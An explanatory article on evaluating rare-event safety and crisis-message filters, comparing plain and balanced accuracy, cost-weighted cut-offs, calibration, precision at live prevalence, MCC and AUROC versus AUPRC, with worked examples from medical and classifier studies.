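Q has the higher plain accuracy when prevalence is above 5.1%, and P does when it is below. The formula works for any two filters where one has the higher sensitivity and the other the higher specificity, including published crisis filters. If one filter is better on both rates, it is the better choice at every prevalence, however heavily each kind of mistake is weighted.

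Now suppose the filters screen a million messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. P misses 400 of them and raises 999 false alarms. Q misses 50 and raises 19,980 false alarms. Plain accuracy is therefore 99.86% for P and 98.0% for Q. The table gives the total cost of each filter's mistakes, counting each false alarm as one unit.

| Price of a miss | Filter P | Filter Q | Flag nothing | Lowest cost |
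|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain accuracy) | 1,399 | 20,030 | 1,000 | Flag nothing |
| 20 | 8,999 | 20,980 | 20,000 | P |
| 100 | 40,999 | 24,980 | 100,000 | Q |
| 999 (balanced accuracy) | 400,599 | 69,930 | 999,000 | Q |

Replacing P with Q avoids 350 misses and adds 18,981 false alarms, or about 54 false alarms for each miss avoided. Q is therefore the better filter only if a miss is at least about 54 times as bad as a false alarm. In general, the filter with the higher sensitivity wins if

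price of a miss > (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × difference in specificity / difference in sensitivity

At 0.1% prevalence, these two filters tie if one miss is as bad as 54 false alarms. The break-even number is 5.4 at 1% prevalence and 109 at 0.05%. At 0.1%, plain accuracy counts a miss as one false alarm and balanced accuracy counts it as 999, so each score favors the same filter however the company values a miss. Balanced accuracy therefore favors the wrong filter if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and plain accuracy does if it is as bad as 100.

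Q is also worse than flagging nothing in the row where a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Its false alarms outweigh the 950 harmful messages it catches whenever that ratio is below about 21, so a filter with a balanced accuracy of 96.5% can do more harm than good.

The two unknowns, prevalence and price, can also go on a single axis. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, a short comment on how to compare classifiers, describes *cost curves*, which plot expected cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, against a number that combines them. That number is the share of the greatest possible cost that comes from misses:

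price × prevalence / (price × prevalence + 1 − prevalence)

Each classifier is a straight line on this plot, and two classifiers swap rank where their lines cross. In the comment's example, which uses data on Japanese credit applications, a full decision tree and a one-level tree cross at about 0.45. Filters P and Q cross at 0.051, which is also their crossover prevalence. Balanced accuracy always compares filters at 0.5 on this axis, while plain accuracy compares them at the prevalence. An evaluator who is unsure how serious each kind of mistake is can mark the plausible range on the axis and check whether the lines cross inside it. If they do not, further argument about how serious the mistakes are will not change the choice of filter.

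### Estimating the price

The number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one more real crisis depends on what follows a flag. A banner with crisis lines does little harm when shown to someone who doesn't need it, so accepting several hundred may be reasonable, and Q would be the better filter. A message to a relative about a crisis that isn't happening could do real damage. The same company might then accept fewer than 54 and choose P, even though it is looking for the same thing in both cases.

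The direct method is to ask how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss. Lombardo and colleagues cite two studies of bankruptcy prediction that did this. One estimated that wrongly judging a company solvent costs about 35 times as much as the opposite mistake, and the other estimated between 10 and 50 times as much.

When nobody can say how many false alarms a miss is worth, Lombardo and colleagues suggest inferring the number from how people rank imaginary classifiers. Suppose that 5% of cases are positive. Someone who prefers a classifier that misses nothing but wrongly flags 60% of the negatives to one that flags nothing must think a miss is worth more than 11.4 false alarms. If that person also prefers a classifier that gets 60% of each class wrong to one that flags everything, they must think a miss is worth less than 12.7.

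This precision is a little suspicious. If the same person gave the same answers about a filter for traffic in which 0.1% of messages are harmful, the range would be 599 to 666. People who judge filters by percentages may not notice how many messages each percentage represents, so they should be given the imaginary results as counts.

Giving every miss the same weight also means assuming that all misses are equally bad. Lombardo and colleagues tested this assumption on customer data and found that weighted accuracy stopped tracking total cost well when about 2% of customers or fewer accounted for 60% of revenue or more. A crisis filter may face a similar problem, since missing one message about an imminent suicide attempt could matter more than missing many vague ones. The remedy is to measure sensitivity separately on the most serious cases. False alarms may not all be equally harmful either.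 Once reviewers have more flags than they can read, each additional false alarm also delays help for someone who needs it.

### When plain accuracy is the right score

Plain accuracy is the right score when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and the test set has the same prevalence as live traffic. Few filters that look for threats or crises meet both conditions, but a classifier that routes messages to one of two review teams might, if correcting a mistake in either direction takes one transfer.

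Plain accuracy can also rank filters well when costs are unequal. Lombardo and colleagues generated many sets of random predictions for two business problems, customers leaving a company and borrowers defaulting, and ranked them by total cost and by a range of scores. Plain accuracy agreed well with total cost when mistakes on the larger class cost more. For a filter, that would mean false alarms are worse than misses. Scores that correct for imbalance, including Youden's J, agreed with total cost only when a miss cost about (1 − prevalence) / prevalence times as much as a false alarm.

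Another simulation in the same paper estimates the money lost by using the wrong score to choose a model. But the sensitivity of its candidate models is the square of their false positive rate, which makes them worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy is then highest for models that flag nothing or everything, so the estimated losses are no guide to what would happen with useful filters.

Plain accuracy can also reflect any cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, if the make-up of the test set can be chosen. Lombardo and colleagues derive a condition equivalent to setting the test set's ratio of harmful to harmless messages equal to the ratio in live traffic multiplied by that relative cost. If 0.1% of live messages are harmful and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the test ratio is 100 × 1/999, so about 9.1% of the test messages should be harmful. Plain accuracy on that set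 ranks filters by the cost of their mistakes in live traffic, as long as each filter has the same miss rate and false-alarm rate there as on the test set.

### The best cut-off for each price

The price also determines where to put the cut-off. This is simplest when a filter's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that of all the messages with a score of 0.2, for example, 20% really are harmful. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a message is harmful. Passing the message has an expected cost of *p* × miss cost, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × false-alarm cost. Flagging is cheaper when

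*p* > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

Plain accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so the best cut-off is 0.5, and the filter should flag a message only if it is more likely than not to be harmful. Balanced accuracy weights a false alarm in proportion to 1 / (1 − prevalence) and a miss in proportion to 1 / prevalence. The best cut-off is the false-alarm weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which simplifies to the prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, the filter should flag every message with a probability of harm above 0.1%, which means every message more suspicious than average. If a miss is instead treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is 1/21, or 4.8%. If it is treated as 100 times as bad, the best cut-off is 1/101, or just under 1%.

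The rule also works in reverse. Any cut-off on a calibrated probability implies that a missed crisis counts (1 − cut-off) / cut-off times as much as a false alarm, so an operator who chooses a cut-off sets this weight even if they refuse to state one.

Many filters produce scores between 0 and 1 that are not calibrated probabilities for live traffic, often because developers train them on sets with a far larger share of harmful messages than real traffic. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example with 679 lung nodules, 357 of them malignant. With a cut-off of 0.5, a model trained on these nodules classified about three-quarters of each class correctly. In a screening programme where one nodule in a hundred is malignant, it would call back almost one person in four for further tests.

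If only the prevalence differs between training and live use, a simple formula from Ferrer corrects the score. For a filter trained on an evenly split set, the correction is to multiply the odds from the score by the live ratio of positives to negatives. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At 0.1% live prevalence, the odds become 9 to 999, so the probability that the message is harmful is only about 0.9%. If missing a harmful message is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off on the original scale is about 0.91, so the filter should let this message pass.

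A score of 0.5 from this filter corresponds to a live probability of 0.1%, which is the best cut-off under balanced accuracy. A developer who trains on an evenly split set and keeps the usual cut-off of 0.5 therefore treats one miss as being as bad as 999 false alarms, probably without meaning to. Le Folgoc and colleagues would rather correct the training, because a model trained with the wrong prevalence may also learn the wrong associations. A company that buys a filter usually can't retrain it, but it can often move the cut-off.

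### Comparing filters at every cut-off

P and Q might be the same model with two different cut-offs. To separate a model's quality from the choice of cut-off, evaluators compare whole ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false positive rate. Lowering the invented filter's cut-off moves it along its curve, from a false positive rate of 0.3% and a sensitivity of 55% to a false positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 95%. The cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy gives the point on the curve farthest above the diagonal, where a filter that guesses at random would fall.

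The best cut-off changes with the weight given to a miss. At 0.1% prevalence, if one miss counts as much as 100 false positives, lowering the cut-off is worthwhile only while each additional percentage point of false positive rate brings at least ten more points of sensitivity, whereas balanced accuracy requires only one.

The area under this curve (the previous section's AUC, often called *AUROC* in medical papers) runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, but it measures only how well a model ranks messages. In one of the lung-nodule experiments by Le Folgoc and colleagues, a model trained for a prevalence of 1% had an AUROC of 0.81 but detected none of the malignant nodules in the test set. Its ranking was reasonable, but all its probabilities fell below the cut-off, so lowering the cut-off would have fixed most of the problem.

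AUROC also gives weight to cut-offs that nobody would use. At 0.1% prevalence, a false positive rate of 10% means 99,900 false alarms per million messages, yet nine-tenths of the ROC plot's horizontal axis covers rates even higher than that. Two filters with the same AUROC can differ greatly at the far left of the plot, where a filter for a rare target has to operate.

For this reason, some reports give the *false positive rate at a fixed sensitivity*. The evaluator lowers each filter's cut-off until it catches, say, 95% of the harmful messages, then measures the share of harmless ones it flags. At 95% sensitivity, the invented filter has a false positive rate of 10% and filter Q has a rate of 2%. Q is better at that point however serious a miss is, because both filters miss the same number of harmful messages.

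Fixing sensitivity at 95% is a good way to compare filters but a poor way to set a cut-off. Raising the invented filter's sensitivity from 80% to 95% adds 53 false alarms for each additional harmful message caught when 1% of messages are harmful, and 533 when 0.1% are. Requiring 95% sensitivity everywhere therefore means accepting more false alarms per additional catch where harmful messages are rarer.

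### The objection from medical statistics

Some statisticians would drop both accuracy scores. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures for models that estimate a patient's risk. They checked, among other things, whether each measure is *proper*, meaning that no model can expect to score better on it than a model with the correct probabilities. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025), reports that every measure based on yes-or-no classifications is improper at medically relevant cut-offs other than 0.5 or the true prevalence. The best cut-off is 0.5 for plain accuracy and the true prevalence for balanced accuracy.

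Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets in which about 30% of people had the condition. They set the cut-off at 10%, which implies that missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The model with the correct probabilities had an average balanced accuracy of 0.567. When they distorted its probabilities, pushing those below the prevalence down and those above it up, balanced accuracy rose to 0.679. The distorted model was in effect using the prevalence as its cut-off, which is what balanced accuracy favours. Its decisions were worse under the nine-to-one weighting implied by the doctors' cut-off.

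The researchers found the same pattern in real data on 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of whom had cancer. The model underestimated the risk, so they recalibrated it and kept the cut-off at 10%. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.799 to 0.700. Going by the published rates, the recalibrated model caught 13 more cancers and raised 105 more false alarms, or about eight for each additional cancer. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, this is a slight improvement.

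Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition, and a measure of usefulness such as *net benefit*. A calibration plot compares predicted probabilities with how often the event actually occurred. Net benefit is

net benefit = true positives / all cases − (false positives / all cases) × cut-off / (1 − cut-off)

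The last fraction is one divided by the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts that fraction for each false alarm, so flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. Over a million messages, filter P's 600 true positives and 999 false alarms are then worth as much as 590 true positives with no false alarms, and filter Q's results are worth 750. If a miss is as bad as only 20 false alarms, P comes to 550 and Q to −49. The rankings match those in the cost table because net benefit is a rescaled expected cost. Ferrer prefers the normalized expected cost, in which the useless filter always scores 1.

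When the relative harm of the two mistakes is uncertain, a *decision curve* shows net benefit over a range of cut-offs. Doctors whom the team consulted about the ovarian model chose cut-offs from 5% to 40%, which treat a missed case as 19 times and 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, respectively. Across that range, the model was more useful than operating on everyone or no one. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, also want evaluations to cover many cut-offs and prevalences. They found that papers at three research conferences relied mostly on a fixed cut-off or on the top-ranked cases. They recommend proper measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and offer a version limited to a plausible range of cut-offs.

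This advice requires probabilities, but many safety filters return only yes or no. Their users can't draw a calibration plot or a full ROC curve, or move the cut-off. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends that when the user receives a decision, the evaluation should measure that decision, including the step that turns scores into answers. It prefers expected cost, which requires only the two rates, the prevalence and the costs. Net benefit can also work with yes-or-no answers if the evaluator supplies the relative cost of the two mistakes. Van Calster and colleagues themselves accept sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures, provided that a report gives both.

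## What a high balanced accuracy leaves unsaid about live traffic

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a filter handles harmful and harmless messages, respectively. The number of flags it raises in live traffic and the number that are correct also depend on how many messages people send and how many of those are harmful. Balanced accuracy doesn't account for prevalence, so two filters with the same high score can create very different amounts of work.

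### From a test result to a day of traffic

The calculation needs four inputs: the sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off that will go live, an estimate of live prevalence, and the number of messages per day. The rest is multiplication:

- true positives = messages × prevalence × sensitivity
- misses = messages × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)
- false alarms = messages × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

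Precision is the true positives divided by all the flags. The number of messages cancels, which leaves Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns the chance of a flag given a harmful message into the chance of a harmful message given a flag:

precision = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The denominator is the *flag rate*, the share of all messages that the filter flags.

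Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and has a choice of two filters:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91% | 99% |
| Specificity | 99% | 91% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful messages caught | 910 | 990 |
| Misses | 90 | 10 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 89,910 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 1.1% |

About one in 12 of filter A's flags is correct, compared with one in 92 of filter B's. Replacing A with B avoids 80 misses but adds 79,920 false alarms, or 999 for each miss avoided. At this prevalence, balanced accuracy gives one miss the same weight as 999 false alarms, so the tie between the filters is meaningful only to an operator who agrees with that weighting.

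Precision falls quickly as harmful messages get rarer, even if both of a filter's rates stay the same:

| Prevalence | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| 1% | 47.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Both filters look precise on an evenly split test set. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) point out in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* that precision falls toward zero as prevalence does, unless the false positive rate is extremely small.

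The same rule is simpler in odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that any message is harmful, multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). This ratio is 91 for filter A and 11 for filter B. A filter with 95% balanced accuracy can have any ratio from 10 upwards. The ratio is 10 if the filter has 100% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and infinite if it has 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. At 0.1% prevalence, a filter with 95% balanced accuracy could therefore have a precision anywhere between 1% and 100%.

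Live prevalence is usually the least certain input. If the true figure is half the estimate, the number of misses halves and precision nearly halves, but filter A's false alarms rise only from 9,990 to 9,995. An operator can therefore work out how many reviewers to hire without knowing the prevalence well. An error in specificity affects that number much more. A published "99%" could be rounded from anything between 98.5% and 99.5%, which means about 5,000 to 15,000 false alarms a day.

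After launch, the operator can compare the actual flag rate with the predicted one without labelling any messages. Filter A should flag 1.09% of traffic. If it flags 3%, either harmful messages are far more common than expected or its specificity on live messages is nearer 97%. Such surprises are likely when the test set consists of unusually hard cases. OpenAI cautions that error rates from its tests on difficult mental health conversations are "not representative of average production traffic", because it selects examples likely to make the model fail. Those tests grade the chatbot's replies, but error rates for a filter tested on similarly hard cases would also be unrepresentative of live traffic.

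### OpenAI's trade-off between precision and recall

When OpenAI explains how it estimates how many ChatGPT conversations show distress, it describes this problem as a trade-off between precision and recall (sensitivity). It has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

Its comparison with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 matches its own estimate of how often messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that prevalence, fewer than 1% of the flags from a filter with A's sensitivity and specificity would be correct. For half its flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the filter would need a specificity of about 99.991%.

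The usual way to increase a model's specificity is to raise its cut-off, which lowers recall. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how many unsafe conversations OpenAI missed in order to limit false alarms. The company acknowledges that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers it reports.

### The RARE25 challenge

A recent medical imaging competition, the RARE25 challenge, measured the gap between good test scores and clinical usefulness. Eleven teams from seven countries submitted software to detect neoplasia, abnormal growth that can be an early cancer, in patients with Barrett's oesophagus. This change in the lining of the gullet raises the risk of cancer, so patients have regular examinations with a camera, but neoplasia is rare and often subtle. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report on the challenge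 in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*. They warn that "even balanced accuracy may overestimate clinical usefulness", because a model with a low false positive rate can still raise a prohibitive number of false alarms at real prevalence.

The teams received 3,095 training images, 158 of them with neoplasia. The organisers kept a hidden test set of 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia. Neoplasia therefore appeared in 12% of the test images, far more than doctors would see in practice. To imitate practice, the organisers drew 1,000 random samples from the test set, each with all the normal images but only one neoplasia image for every hundred normal ones. The main score was precision at 90% sensitivity.

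On the full test set, the winning team's software had an AUROC of 0.920, which most readers would take for a strong result. Its precision was 32% on that set, but its median precision in the realistic samples was 3.5%, and no team reached 4%.

Bayes' rule accounts for nearly all of this drop. A precision of 32% at 90% sensitivity on the full set implies a false positive rate of about 27% and a balanced accuracy of about 82%. With those rates and one positive for every hundred negatives, precision should be 3.3%, close to the 3.5% that the organisers measured. If one image in a thousand showed neoplasia, precision would be about 0.3%.

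Another team's results show how much precision can fall when a model must find more of the positive cases. On held-out images, the team's model had a plain accuracy of 97.25%, although flagging nothing would have scored about 95%. At the cut-off used for that result, the model found 66% of the neoplasia images, with a precision of 78%. When the team lowered the cut-off to find 90% of them, precision fell to 8.9%.

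The two rates can also get worse on new data. The second-placed team's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 in tests on different parts of the training images, but 0.771 on a separate development set. Bayes' rule corrects for a change in prevalence, but not for images or messages that are harder to classify than those in the test.

### What the false alarms cost

Bulgakov and Turchin list the usual harms of false alarms: wasted time and money, overloaded staff, loss of trust in the system, and real alarms that people ignore because they have seen too many false ones. How much each matters depends on what happens after the filter flags something.

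If people review every flag, spending one minute on each and working eight hours a day, filter A needs about 23 reviewers and filter B about 190. If the service can check only 5,000 flags a day and picks them at random, reviewers will find about 417 harmful messages a day with filter A and 54 with filter B, even though B is more sensitive. Checking the highest-scoring flags first would help, if the filter provides scores.

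Reviewers also make mistakes, and a stream of harmless messages may cause more of them. Jaspers and colleagues cite research on visual search in which people overlook rare targets disproportionately often. If the same happens with text, B's advantage could disappear even with enough staff. B catches 80 more harmful messages than A, but if its reviewers wrongly dismiss one in ten of the harmful messages they see, only 891 reach someone who can help, fewer than the 910 that A's reviewers would pass on if they made no mistakes.

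When a filter automatically blocks the messages it flags, false alarms affect users directly. Filter A blocks one harmless message in 100, and B blocks one in 11. If false alarms occurred at random, someone who sends 20 harmless messages would have an 18% chance of at least one block with A and an 85% chance with B. False alarms probably cluster, so a novelist or a nurse may be blocked constantly while most people never notice the filter.

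A second filter can remove many of the false alarms before they reach anyone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses this design against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A first classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange, and a more accurate one checks only what the first flags. The first can flag many exchanges because a flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal. According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges, while the whole system has a false positive rate of 0.05% on live traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier version.

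Filter B could therefore be a good first stage, despite its 1.1% precision. If A then checked everything that B flagged, and the two made their mistakes independently, the pair would catch 901 of the 1,000 harmful messages and raise about 900 false alarms, for a precision of 50%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because classifiers often flag the same harmless messages. If B flags every harmless message that A flags, all of A's 9,990 false alarms remain, so the pair needs to be tested together.

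### The dispute over the Matthews correlation coefficient

Some researchers want a single score that takes precision into account as well as sensitivity and specificity. Their usual candidate is the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which the biochemist B. W. Matthews used in 1975 to judge predictions of a protein's structure. It is the ordinary correlation between the true class and the filter's answer, with both written as 0 or 1. With TP and TN for true positives and true negatives, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, the formula is

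MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1, with an expected value of 0 for guessing. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that it is Youden's J multiplied by a factor that depends on prevalence and the flag rate:

MCC = J × √(prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / (flag rate × (1 − flag rate)))

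Filters A and B both have a J of 0.90. At 0.1% prevalence, A flags 1.09% of messages, and its MCC is 0.304 times its J, or 0.27. B flags 9.09%, and its MCC is 0.110 times its J, or 0.10. A filter that flagged exactly as many messages as are harmful would have an MCC equal to its J. When harmful messages are rare, the more a filter over-flags, the further its MCC falls below its J.

In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommended MCC over F1 and plain accuracy. The 2021 paper extends the argument to balanced accuracy. A high MCC guarantees that sensitivity, specificity, precision, and the share of passed messages that are harmless are all high. A high balanced accuracy guarantees the first two and at least one of the others. When harmful messages are rare, precision is the one that can be low.

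In one example from Chicco and colleagues, 101 people out of 100,001 are ill. A test detects 100 of them and wrongly flags 5,000 healthy people. Its balanced accuracy is 0.97, but its precision is only 2% and its MCC is 0.136. They still see value in the test, because a positive result makes illness 19 times as likely as before and a negative result nearly rules it out.

Chicco and colleagues are harsher about an example in which the rare class is the negative one. A classifier gets 90,000 of 100,000 positives right and 9 of 10 negatives. Balanced accuracy is 0.90 and MCC is 0.027. They call balanced accuracy "clearly misleading" here because only 9 of the classifier's 10,009 negative answers are correct. With the labels swapped, however, this classifier is much like the medical test. It finds most of the rare cases, but nearly all of its alarms are false. Whether such a classifier is any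 good depends on what happens to the people it flags, which MCC doesn't measure.

Their example with real data is weaker. They trained four kinds of classifier to recognise colon cancer from gene activity in 62 people. A decision tree had the highest MCC, but a different method had the highest balanced accuracy. Each test set contained only about a dozen people, and the comparison leaves out the resulting uncertainty. It therefore shows that the two scores can disagree, but not which of the two classifiers was better.

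MCC can also give a higher score to a filter that most operators of a crisis service would reject. A hypothetical filter C that catches only 91 of the 1,000 harmful messages in the daily million, but never raises a false alarm, would have an MCC of 0.30. A's MCC is only 0.27, although it catches 910. A raises about 12 false alarms for each extra harmful message it catches. Anyone willing to accept more than that should choose A, so MCC, like the two accuracy scores, has a built-in trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful messages that may not suit the product.

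Ferrer objects to MCC on similar grounds. If two systems have the same J, MCC is higher for the one whose decisions are more lopsided, which Ferrer regards as rewarding arbitrary behaviour that need not mean better performance. The preference is less arbitrary when the target is rare, because fewer flags at the same J mean higher precision. But the correlation formula determines how much higher MCC is, and it doesn't account for the cost of reviewing a flag.

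The most common complaint about MCC is that it changes with the make-up of the test set. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with invented results for a model that predicts the properties of chemicals. On 2,000 compounds, 60% of them positive, the model has a sensitivity of 68%, a specificity of 85% and an MCC of 0.520. The testers then remove 1,000 compounds of a kind the model was not built for. Sensitivity rises to 71% and specificity to 89%, but MCC drops to 0.377 because 90% of the remaining compounds are positive. In another example, sensitivity and specificity both fall while MCC rises.

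Chicco and colleagues concede that MCC can favor the worse of two classifiers when their test sets differ in prevalence. In their example, one publication reports a classifier with 70% sensitivity and specificity on an evenly split set, and another reports a classifier with 80% for both on a set with 5% positives. The first has an MCC of 0.4 and the second 0.3, although the second classifier is better on either set. They advise readers to use J to compare results from different datasets and to judge how close a classifier is to guessing. If the prevalence in a test set is arbitrary, they say it might be best to ignore MCC and precision. Most test sets for safety filters have an arbitrary prevalence, because their makers choose how many harmful examples to include.

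Stronger claims have spread despite that concession. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) recounts how a researcher named Zhu challenged the statement that MCC is a balanced measure that works even when classes differ greatly in size. That wording appears to come from Wikipedia editors, not from MCC's advocates in the journals. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations for radiologists, still presents MCC as a robust answer to class imbalance, but it also tells them to check whether a study's prevalence matches that of their own patients.

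Guesné and colleagues propose a *balanced MCC*, which is the value MCC would have if half the cases were positive:

balanced MCC = J / √(1 − (sensitivity − specificity)²)

In the chemical example, MCC adjusted to remove the effect of prevalence rises from 0.538 to 0.610, in line with the two rates. But it is 0.90 for both filters A and B, so it no longer reflects their difference in precision, which was the reason for using MCC. No score calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone can reflect precision in live traffic, because precision also depends on prevalence.

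The two camps are therefore answering different questions. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, want a score that stays the same when the class mix of the test set changes, since they use classifiers to compare how often different models misbehave. Someone who runs a filter wants to know how it will perform at the prevalence in their live traffic. The general formula of Guesné and colleagues can help with that too, because it gives MCC for any prevalence. Entering the live prevalence makes results from different test sets comparable and still distinguishes A from B. But the same inputs also give precision, misses and false alarms, which are easier to act on than a correlation of 0.27.

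Even sensitivity and specificity depend on prevalence when some labels are wrong. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. He then mislabelled 10% of the cases in each class, independently of the classifier's errors. Measured sensitivity fell from 80% to 50%, because half of the cases labelled positive were actually negative. When the labels and the classifier were wrong about the same cases, the scores were too high. With 30% of labels wrong in this way, a classifier no better than chance reached a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of up to 0.65.

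The effect is much larger at the prevalence of a crisis filter. If 1% of the labels in each class were wrong in the daily million messages, 9,990 harmless messages would be labelled harmful, along with 990 that really are. Filter A, with a true sensitivity of 91%, would then appear to catch only 9% of harmful messages. Its measured balanced accuracy would drop to about 54%, so balanced accuracy would also depend on prevalence.

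### AUROC or the area under the precision-recall curve

A similar argument concerns scores that cover every cut-off. A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against sensitivity as the cut-off moves, and many researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, the *AUPRC*. When no cut-off is available, Chicco and Jurman advise looking at both AUROC and AUPRC but focusing on AUPRC. The common justification for favouring AUPRC is that AUROC is misleading when positives are rare.

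McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They imagine setting the cut-off at the score of each positive in turn and averaging over the results:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate / flag rate)

Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to false alarms at high cut-offs, where the filter flags few messages. AUPRC therefore rewards a model most for correcting mistakes among its highest scores, while AUROC gives equal credit for each correction that puts two neighbouring messages in the right order. "A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" argues that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter in use, and that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. It reports a search of more than 1.5 million papers, which found 424 that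 claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are worse than false alarms, since the cut-off will then be low and the order of the highest scores won't affect what the filter misses. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse, for example in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They also found that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, choosing changes to a model by AUPRC mainly helped the group with 5% prevalence, and in the more realistic version the ranking of cases in the group with 1% prevalence got worse. The evidence from real datasets was mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. A company whose users write in several languages could have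 this problem if crisis messages are more common in one of them.

A crisis filter doesn't fit either recommendation well. Misses are harmful, which points to AUROC, but a limited number of reviewers can handle only a low flag rate, which makes the highest scores important and points to AUPRC. AUPRC also changes with prevalence, as precision does. In RARE25, the winning team had the highest AUPRC on the full test set, at 0.822, but with one positive per hundred negatives the runner-up had the highest median AUPRC, at 0.532. Jaspers and colleagues conclude that neither AUROC nor AUPRC shows the burden of false alarms, and that reporting precision at the sensitivity doctors need, along with its uncertainty, is essential for surveillance tasks. A safety filter can be judged the same way, with precision calculated at the prevalence in its own traffic.

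## Building the test set and stating the uncertainty

One test set rarely gives good estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence at once. A set that resembles live traffic has too few harmful messages to measure sensitivity well, while a set with plenty of harmful messages can't show how common they are in live traffic. Anyone reading a test result therefore needs to know where the messages came from and how many were harmful.

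### Three designs

An operator can measure everything they want to know from a random sample of live traffic, including prevalence, the flag rate and precision, but rare content requires a lot of labelling. If 0.05% of messages show suicidal indicators, a sample of 10,000 contains about five. If the filter catches four of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, and one more catch or miss would change that by 20 points. Collecting 100 such messages would mean labelling about 200,000.

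An evenly split test set needs far fewer messages, since 200 include 100 harmful ones. Plain and balanced accuracy are equal on such a set, so readers can infer almost nothing about accuracy in use from a high "accuracy" there. A filter that scores 93% on it could have a plain accuracy anywhere from 86% to almost 100% in traffic where 0.1% of messages are harmful.

Even splits also waste harmless messages, which are easy to find. *ImDrug* (2022), a benchmark for drug discovery, notes that balancing a very uneven dataset severely limits the size of the test set. With 40 harmful messages, an even split allows only 40 harmless ones. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages would have a 13% chance of showing no false alarms in that test.

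A test set containing only messages that should be flagged can measure sensitivity but not specificity, so balanced accuracy is undefined. A filter that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. F1 doesn't account for false alarms here either, because precision is automatically 100% when the set has no harmless messages. A filter that catches 89% of the messages in such a set has an F1 of 94%, however many false alarms it would raise elsewhere. The design still suits some questions, such as which kinds of crisis message a filter tends to miss.

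### Sampling the two classes separately

A better plan is usually to collect as many harmful messages as possible, take a large random sample of harmless ones from live traffic, and estimate prevalence separately. In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020) give prevalence, sensitivity and specificity separate probability distributions, so a user can replace the test set's prevalence with the population's and leave the other two alone. They have medical studies in mind, where researchers often add extra patients with a rare disease.

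Reviewers have to look for harmful messages among those the filter passed as well as those it flagged. If the harmful messages in the test set all come from the filter's own flags, the set leaves out every one the filter missed, and its measured sensitivity would be 100%.

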